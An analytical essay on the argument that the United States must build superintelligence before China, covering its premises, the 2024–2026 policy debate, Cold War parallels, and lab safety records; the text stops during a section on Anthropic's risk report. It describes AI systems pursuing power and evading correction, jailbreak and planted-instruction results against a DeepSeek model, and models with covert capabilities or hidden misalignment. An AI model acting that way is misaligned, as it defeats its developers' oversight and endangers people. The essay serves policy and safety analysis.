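# Building Superintelligence First to Stop a Rival From Building It Unsafely: The Defensive Argument and Its Use Against Treaties

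## The argument and its five premises

Since about 2024, some American officials, advisers and company heads have argued that the United States must build the most powerful artificial intelligence before China does, because the world would be in greater danger if China built it first. This is the best-known example of the defensive argument, the claim that a state must build superintelligence first because a rival would otherwise build it unsafely. A Chinese planner could make the same argument about the United States.

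Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most economically or militarily relevant mental work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Usage varies, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set the bar for AGI at the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, which is closer to what others call superintelligence. The choice of term affects the argument. A country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, in which case being first would matter less. The reason to hurry is strongest for superintelligence, assuming its first owner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

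Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it. In the usual account, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum repeat, developers may end up with a system whose goals differ from human ones. The system may learn to seek power and resources because they help with almost any goal. It may succeed because, by assumption, it is more capable than the people overseeing it. Alignment research is the attempt to prevent this by making systems act as their makers or users intend.

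A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind, even if neither side wants a fight. In a 2025 analysis of the racing argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb and prompted the Soviet Union to build its own arsenal. Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that if superintelligence could remove a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, Chinese and Russian leaders would rationally see an American project as a threat to their survival, however Americans described it. The case for racing already rests on the assumption that states seek survival rather than conquest, and an advocate who believes this of Washington has to allow that it may also be true of Beijing.

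### The five premises

Advocates seldom lay out the steps between "China might build it" and "so we must". Written out, there are five:

1. The rival will build superintelligence if we do not.
2. The rival's system would be less safe than ours.
3. Building first lets us stop the rival.
4. We can race and still be safe enough.
5. Nothing else works as well.

Other writers divide the argument differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind racing: AGI is feasible soon, control of it gives a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. Mateusz distinguishes three theses: AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, American dominance would be good, and racing remains America's best option once rivals have reacted. Both lists describe a contest for national advantage. The defensive argument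 adds a claim about safety, so it also needs a premise comparing the two projects (premise 2) and one giving an assurance about one's own project (premise 4).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, touched on all five premises in one chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series. He expected "extraordinary efforts" from the Chinese Communist Party once it grasped the importance of AGI. He thought China could compete by stealing the algorithms and building more power supply and bigger computing clusters than the United States could, and that it might proceed with less caution. He wrote that America should get ahead and then "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". He believed it had done this with nuclear weapons by offering help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for a ban on the weapons' spread. Once it was clear that the United States would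 win, he thought, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits.

Aschenbrenner answered the worry about haste by arguing that a longer lead would leave more time for safety checks. He argued that a country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were under control, while a country only two months ahead could not and would "almost certainly" race through. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because a party could break out of it too easily.

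His reasons for expecting a Chinese effort depend largely on what the United States does. He expected Western laboratories to lead in AI by default, Chinese leaders to notice the rapid progress, and Chinese spies to steal the results. This is a reason to think China would follow, but Premise 1 makes the stronger claim that China would build superintelligence even if the United States held back.

### Two meanings of "unsafe"

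A rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, including the rival. Or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list these as separate catastrophes, takeover by a misaligned system and misuse of an aligned one. They observe that the two rest on different assumptions, so doubt about one is little reason to doubt the other. Speakers often call both "unsafe" without distinguishing them, but the five premises look quite different depending on which catastrophe the speaker means.

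| Premise | Fear that the rival loses control | Fear that the rival dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rival will build it | Yes, and the danger is there whether it builds first or fifth | Yes, and it must build first or nearly so |
| 2. Its system would be less safe | Requires a gap in engineering skill and care | Requires only that the rival would use its power worse |
| 3. Building first stops it | The winner must halt the rival for good, or make it careful | A counterweight to the rival's system may be enough |
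| 4. We can race safely | The whole case turns on this comparison of risks | Also required: nobody can use a system that nobody controls |
| 5. Nothing else works as well | Harder to defend, since both sides fear the same accident | Easier to defend, since one side's gain is the other's loss |

Some invented figures show how demanding the premises are in the loss-of-control version. Suppose that if state A holds back, there is a 50 per cent chance that state B builds superintelligence, and a 40 per cent chance that B then loses control of it. Holding back therefore leaves a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Suppose also that if A builds first and keeps control, it stops B three times in four, which cuts the risk from B to 5 per cent. Racing then makes the world safer only if A's own chance of losing control is below about 16 per cent. A could be a safer builder than B and still increase the risk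 by racing. If A's chance of losing control were 20 per cent, half of B's, the total risk would rise slightly, to 24 per cent.

This calculation counts less against the domination version, because its advocate may think a world under the rival's permanent rule would be nearly as bad as one under a runaway machine. It still counts to some extent, though, as Katzke and Futerman argue that the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also means that losing control of it would threaten the existence of the state that built it.

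The versions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the United States should share safety methods with China. If the fear is that Chinese engineers will lose control, the United States should want them to have the best safety methods available, and giving those methods away might cost less than winning a race. If the fear is that Chinese leaders will use an obedient superintelligence to rule others, the United States should be least willing to share methods that make AI more obedient. Evidence for one fear also tends to weaken the other. The harder superintelligence is to control, the less likely a hasty rival is to end up with a usable weapon, and if even a careless project can keep control, an accident is less of a worry. A speaker can consistently hold both fears as alternatives, since either outcome would be bad, but has to give each one less weight as the other becomes more likely.

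### Who has made the argument

Talk of an "AI race" is older than the defensive argument. Mateusz cites a 2020 House Armed Services Committee report that urged the United States to win one, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's warning to the Senate in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress". These seem to be ordinary worries about industrial competition, or at least leave unclear whether more was at stake. By his account, the defensive argument became prominent only in 2024, mainly through Aschenbrenner's essay and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

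Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported its plan to promote democracy. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Katzke and Futerman cite the phrase as language that gives Chinese and Russian leaders good reason to fear for their security. Tegmark, in *The AGI entente delusion*, reports that others in the same circles privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

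In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Mateusz relays the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the Commission cited no evidence of the Chinese government seeking AGI for decisive advantage. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title.

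Harris and Harris (2025) made the most detailed case for a state programme in *America's Superintelligence Project*, after spending a year on it and interviewing more than a hundred specialists, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators and researchers at the leading laboratories. They wanted a new and heavily guarded data centre, a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, and an operation to disrupt similar projects abroad. They also conceded that superintelligence might be impossible to control, and wrote that this should weigh heavily in national strategy. Their summary ends by saying that either China building superintelligence first or America being unable to control its own would be far worse than the cost and disruption of acting.

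That pairing is typical. Harris and Harris attach the fear of domination to China and the fear of lost control to the United States. Aschenbrenner does much the same. In *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that China might be less cautious and so move faster and overtake America, but he describes losing control of AI as a danger that a close race would create for America's own project. The claim most clearly about safety, that a rival must not build superintelligence because the rival would lose control of it, is hard to find in either text. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Amodei's essay of January 2026 listed AI seizing power for itself and autocratic states using it for repression as separate dangers, and said that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

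By the autumn of 2026 the leading companies and the White House had come to disagree about how fast AI should advance. In early September Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race and that if it pulled away "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Days later Amodei published a call to slow the pace of improvement, and on 12 September Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, joined him in backing a coordinated slowdown. President Trump responded the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" and that those raising the alarm were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). The commentator Elliot Leavy sided with the president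 in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

Bessent and Trump both spoke of a lead in AI generally, without naming superintelligence, and both had Chinese power in mind, so neither was strictly making a safety claim. Trump thinks that the feared accidents "won't happen", so he cannot easily cite the risk of a Chinese accident as his reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman had noted in 2024 that most American politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, and that a country can pursue this without racing to superintelligence.

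The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that in early October Trump turned down appeals for joint safety work, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping the week before. However, the White House had already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two leaders were due to continue their talks on AI in Shenzhen in November.

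Amodei did not give up the defensive case when he asked for a slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that a decision not to build AI would either deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, but that "building it too fast is reckless", and presented his plan as one that would preserve America's lead. In November he went further in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also rejected it because he believed AI can be built safely, and he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise, which makes premise 4 a condition of his case for continuing at all.

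Amodei's critics that autumn questioned the stakes as well as the speed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard objected that Amodei had not said which capabilities the lead must cover, or how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. Bauschard also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to overcome those other factors. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, doubted the race itself, and compared the alarm over the Chinese model DeepSeek in January 2025 with that over the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

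### When a company makes the case for itself

The Commission and the Harrises asked for a state programme, but private companies build America's frontier systems, and government policy in the autumn of 2026 left that work to them. On 29 September, six of these companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

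A company can use the defensive argument in two ways. It can use the national version when dealing with government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI, which opposed certain rules, including some on copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 policy paper that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". A company can also make the argument on its own behalf, with other companies as the rivals. Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community that believes superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own group, such as their company, to build it.

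A company making this argument for itself can easily support premise 1, since its competitors are plainly building already. Premise 3 is the weak point, because a state that builds superintelligence first might use export controls, treaties or force to stop others, and a company has none of these. Amodei relies instead on example and market pressure. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which good safety practices attract staff and customers, so competitors copy them. He denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". On his account, Anthropic reduces risk by working at the frontier and changing how others build, and it does not have to finish first. He grants, however, that the effect is stronger for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

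The national and company versions can also conflict. Harris and Harris judged that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, so a private company's advances might reach the Chinese state before they helped American security agencies. They wrote, "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose." If they were right, a company that justifies racing as a way to beat China may be supplying China with research.

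## Whether the rival would build it

The defensive argument rests on the forecast that China will build superintelligence even if the United States does not. For that to happen, someone in China with enough authority and money must want superintelligence, China must have the chips and people to build it, and the work must continue after an American halt. Most published evidence concerns what China wants now, but the argument depends more on what China would do after an American halt, which is harder to find out.

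Evidence that China is in no hurry to build superintelligence considerably weakens the domination version of the argument. It weakens the loss-of-control version much less, because even a late Chinese project could go out of control.

### What China wants

China's national plans for AI mostly concern industry. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and later policies have pushed AI into factories and public services. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from a security institute at Tsinghua University, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University compares the two countries' routes to AGI. Lu writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. According to Lu, America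 concentrates its resources on ever better models, while China spreads AI through the economy and builds computing networks and data systems to support it.

Lu overstates the point a little. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. The next month, the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. Lu also describes a different route to AGI rather than a decision to avoid it, and calls AGI a strategic asset that needs long-term investment.

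*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the Chinese strategy as "fast follow". In this account, China accepts that its models will lag by a year or two while it spends a decade building up its own chip industry, and hopes to win by putting slightly weaker AI into robots, drones and factories sooner than America does. The essay infers that Chinese leaders, with the exception of Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, do not really believe in superintelligence, since a government that did would not be so relaxed about arriving a year or two late. The inference is reasonable, but the account of the strategy comes mostly from personal conversations.

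Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat America to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who treats the race largely as rhetoric in his chapter *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) and concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more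 about AI than the officials they lobby and may gain from a competitive policy.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had already argued against racing in 2025, and their new evidence is mostly an absence of public signs that the rival is building superintelligence. A well-kept secret programme would also leave no public signs. But anyone can suspect any country of a secret programme, and advocates of racing have published little positive evidence that the rival has one.

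The best evidence that China would build superintelligence comes from its companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was a certainty and only a starting point, and that the goal was superintelligence. He described three stages: AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. DeepSeek's Liang has also made AGI his company's aim. America's leading laboratories pursued AGI without waiting for a government plan, so the Chinese government's lack of one is only mildly reassuring. But a roadmap to superintelligence also helps a company sell cloud services, and the Chinese government can stop a company's project more easily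 than the American government can.

The Chinese military gives more cause for concern. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, notes that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces. Qi writes that each side treats the other's new deployments as pressure and matches or exceeds them. Qi doubts that this is an ordinary security dilemma, because both countries also want to use the technology to shift the balance in their own favour. A Chinese scholar had little reason to make this up about China in a collection that otherwise calls for cooperation. However, Qi is writing about military AI in general, and an army can want better drones and faster command systems without wanting superintelligence.

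On the public record, some Chinese companies want superintelligence and the Chinese state wants powerful AI for its economy and army, but the state has no visible programme to build superintelligence. The private beliefs of a few leaders would matter more than the public record, and those beliefs could change quickly. Aschenbrenner expected them to change once the leaders noticed how fast AI was improving.

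### Whether China is able to

Chips are China's main weakness. The Astral Codex Ten essay put America's total computing power at ten times China's in 2025, which it equated to a lead of one to two years. It also cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed the sales that Nvidia was then seeking. By these figures, American export policy affected China's capacity more in the short run than anything Chinese leaders could do at home.

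Washington later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced either. China bought few of the chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "a paucity of orders" as the Chinese try to develop their own chips. He thought they were "probably many years behind" in that effort. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

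A government rushing to build superintelligence would presumably buy every good chip it could get, so China's low orders are some evidence that it is not rushing. The low orders would also make sense if China expected a long contest and did not want to depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in chips might suggest. By late 2026 the best openly released Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones, although American companies also had stronger models that they had not released. The gap is small partly because advances in one country soon spread to the other, or spies steal them. This helps China stay close more than it helps China get ahead. The United States also had more private investment in AI in 2025, about $286 billion compared with $12 billion in China, and Chinese state funding makes up only part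 of the difference.

China therefore seems unlikely to build superintelligence first while it is short of chips, but its chances of building it eventually are much better. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If they are right, the loss-of-control version of premise 1 applies to China and many other countries, and beating China would deal with only one of them.

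### What the two governments told each other in autumn 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. After the Washington summit the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

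The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same agreement as a dialogue on artificial intelligence. An American official who warns of Chinese "super intelligence" may therefore mean only Chinese AI, so such a warning is not evidence that China is pursuing the far more capable systems in premise 1.

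Xi asked for more control of AI than Trump did at both autumn meetings. In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Trump resisted curbs; The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) covers both positions. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They agreed on "minimum guardrails", and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The disputes over chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes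 linger*, 2026).

Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is closer to a safety claim than his September remarks, but the danger he had in mind was misuse, not loss of control.

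None of these announcements commits either country not to build superintelligence. An agreement to keep humans in military decisions limits how armies use AI but leaves companies free to make it more capable. Xi's calls for human control are what one would expect both from a ruling party that fears a technology it cannot command and from a government with fewer chips, which would lose less than its rival from common limits. The calls are some evidence of what China would do if America stopped, but weak evidence, because making them requires little sacrifice.

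### Whether China would continue alone

Advocates of racing argue that an American halt would give China a chance to take the lead, which few governments would turn down. Prasad and Welch made a version of this argument in *AI Race*, replying to the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. They compared AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, which had no finishing line, so each side had to worry about its position at every moment. They thought that if China drew level but expected to fall behind again, Xi might feel he had to move against Taiwan now or never. Their argument would hold even if China did not want superintelligence, since a temporary lead in ordinary AI would be enough. It therefore supports keeping America ahead in AI generally, but not the claim that China would build superintelligence regardless. Prasad and Welch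 also repeated reports, which proved premature, that Chinese engineers had already built a language model better than OpenAI's GPT-4.

If the United States halted, China might at least slow down. Its developers would have less to copy if they rely on American advances, and some influential Chinese scientists worry about loss of control. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts a March 2024 meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and American researchers agreed on lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself autonomously. It also notes that in September 2025 an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight.

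If America stopped alone, China would very probably keep improving its AI, though more slowly than before, and nobody can say whether it would go all the way to superintelligence. If both countries stopped under an agreement that each could check, China would be giving up less and would have more reason to comply. "China will build it if we do not" is therefore a more plausible forecast for a lone halt than for a joint one, but people who use it against a treaty need it to be true of a joint halt. Even the Chinese advocates of cooperation see obstacles. Sun Chenghao, in the Tsinghua collection, lists loss of control among the risks that neither country can handle alone, but expects little openness about nuclear weapons and other strategic forces in the near term.

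### The German atomic bomb

Nobody has seen a country race to superintelligence, so the best available evidence comes from earlier weapons programmes that countries started because they feared a rival.

The physicists who urged America to build an atomic bomb had good reason to fear that Germany would build one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist, was still in Germany. Germany had also stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, which Albert Einstein mentioned in his August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. The German army started a uranium project that year.

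In the first half of 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the project. Civilian researchers continued with small reactor experiments. The United States set up the Manhattan Project that summer. It employed well over 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. Many of its scientists at first believed Germany was ahead.

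General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team of soldiers and scientists called the Alsos mission into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got towards an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the captured papers of a German nuclear physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The following April, the team found the last German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group had achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

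Work on the American bomb continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he left before the end of the year. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 essay he recalled why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was recalling that remark some forty years later, but the project's military committee had certainly discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943.

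The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, when nobody could have known that the German project would stall. By 1944 the American bomb programme had other purposes, and the end of the German threat made little difference to it. An American superintelligence project might likewise outlast the Chinese threat, particularly if companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in it.

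### The missile gap

The United States soon made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik. American analysts could see little of what was happening at Soviet bases, so they worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and tended to assume that Soviet leaders would want that many.

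| Date of the American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 in place |
| Actual number at operational bases, 1961 | About 4 |

By 1961 the United States had several dozen such missiles and more on submarines, so the gap was in America's favour. Several things had kept the error going. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, argued for higher estimates of Soviet missiles than the other services did. President Eisenhower had doubts, based partly on photographs from spy flights, but would not reveal the source. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. Photographs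 from the first spy satellites brought the estimate down the following year.

The arguments about China have similar weaknesses. People infer what China intends from what it could do, company chiefs make large promises about superintelligence, and American companies that stand to gain from a race raise much of the alarm. Mistakes may also be harder to correct this time because AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

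The American build-up continued after the gap had disappeared from the estimates, and reached 1,054 intercontinental missiles in 1967. In October 1961 Washington announced how far ahead it was. A year later Khrushchev had put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for being behind. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had built the long-range missile force that Americans had wrongly feared in 1958, and by 1972 it had more than 1,500 long-range missiles. Historians disagree about how much the American build-up caused the Soviet one, since Soviet leaders also wanted equality for its own sake and had a powerful arms industry to satisfy.

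### How a wrong estimate comes true

Applied to superintelligence, the process would go like this:

1. American officials see ambiguous signs, such as a company's roadmap or a new data centre, and assume the worst because underestimating China seems the costlier mistake.
2. They speed up their own work, restrict China's access to chips, and say publicly that the winner will dominate the world.
3. Chinese leaders who had thought superintelligence was science fiction see the country that knows most about AI betting heavily on it. They also hear what America hopes to do with it.
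4. They decide that they need their own, and start a large and secret programme.
5. American officials discover the programme and conclude that they were right from the start.

By the fifth step, it is very hard to show that the first estimate was wrong, because a China that had always intended to race would look much the same. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story about it takes hold.

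There is some evidence for parts of it. Qi describes military AI in similar terms. In July 2026 Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. But the Astral Codex Ten essay argues that China has long wanted to be self-sufficient and would develop its own chips whether or not America sold it any. The third step is the crucial one, and there is no public evidence that China's top leaders have taken it. A race also does not always provoke the rival. The German scientists knew so little about the Manhattan Project that the news of Hiroshima astonished them.

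If racing provokes the rival into building superintelligence, the risk America can accept from its own project can fall sharply. The 16 per cent threshold in the earlier invented example depends on the rival being equally likely to build it either way. Suppose instead that the chance of China building it is 20 per cent if America holds back and 70 per cent if America races, with the other figures unchanged. Holding back then leaves a risk of 8 per cent. Racing leaves a risk of 7 per cent from China alone, even though America usually stops it, so America's own chance of losing control would have to be below about 1 per cent for racing to be safer.

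Suppose China has a 70 per cent chance of building superintelligence if America races and a 20 per cent chance if America holds back. An analyst who studied China during the race and reported 70 per cent would be correct, but the 20 per cent figure bears on whether America should hold back. Accurate evidence about how China behaves while America races can therefore mislead about that decision.

### The risk of learning too late

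A state that waits until it is certain its rival is building superintelligence may find out only when the rival has finished. Intelligence agencies underestimate rivals as well as overestimating them. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A superintelligence programme could give even less warning if AI systems were doing most of the research and progress took months instead of years. America also has less time to wait if the best Chinese models are only months behind its own, rather than the one to two years claimed in 2025.

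This is a good reason not to demand proof before acting, but it does not settle which action to take. A government can improve its intelligence on China, protect its laboratories from spies and keep enough chips and researchers to resume work quickly, all without building superintelligence. These steps may alarm China too, though probably less than an open race would. The case for going further is strongest if a few months' delay would be decisive and China would have built superintelligence anyway. A government that goes further could decide at the start what evidence about China would make it stop, which the leaders of the Manhattan Project never did about Germany.

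## Whether one's own project would be safer

If China would build superintelligence anyway, the defensive argument depends on whether its system would be less safe than America's (premise 2) and whether America can race and still be safe enough (premise 4). A race gives both sides a reason to hurry. Advocates therefore need to compare an American project that is trying to win with a Chinese project that could move more slowly because America had held back. Current practice in the two countries is only a starting point for that comparison.

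### How American and Chinese developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that Tegmark co-founded, asks outside experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D minus. Meta and xAI, which are American, also got a D. No company in either country scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

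The best American companies have much better grades than the Chinese ones, but they lead Meta and xAI, which are also American, by about as much. Whether an American victory would be safer depends partly on which American company wins, and a race favors the fastest company, which may not be one with a good grade.

The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish. The institute acknowledged in its previous edition that Chinese companies have weaker norms of voluntary self-governance and openness, and that they already face binding rules. Chinese law requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and be registered with the government before launch, although the officials who run the system care a good deal about political content.

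Tests of the models themselves also favour the American companies. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8 per cent. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely to obey hostile instructions that an attacker had planted in their task. The Center belongs to one of the two competing governments, but the differences are large. However, these tests measured vulnerability to misuse and hijacking. A model that reliably refuses to help criminals could still have aims of its own, so the results are weak evidence of which country would keep control of a superintelligence.

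Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that names dangerous levels of capability and the precautions the company intends to take at each. Individual Chinese companies have published fewer such documents. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of general safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory tested recent models against the framework and found that none crossed a red line. The framework covers loss of control but does not bind the companies most likely to build superintelligence.

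The American frameworks are more detailed, but they make allowances for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's framework no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the campaigner Nathan Calvin listed this among his complaints, and that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed to decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

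Outside reviewers have seen much more of the American companies than of the Chinese ones. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese developer did. On the public evidence, the leading American companies are more careful than the Chinese ones and much more open. Nobody has measured how much this reduces the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and the defensive argument depends on a rough estimate of that reduction.

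### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic had the joint best grade in the index, so its record is a favourable test of premise 4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) said its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The report also said it was very unlikely that a model was severely misaligned throughout without the company knowing. If one were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

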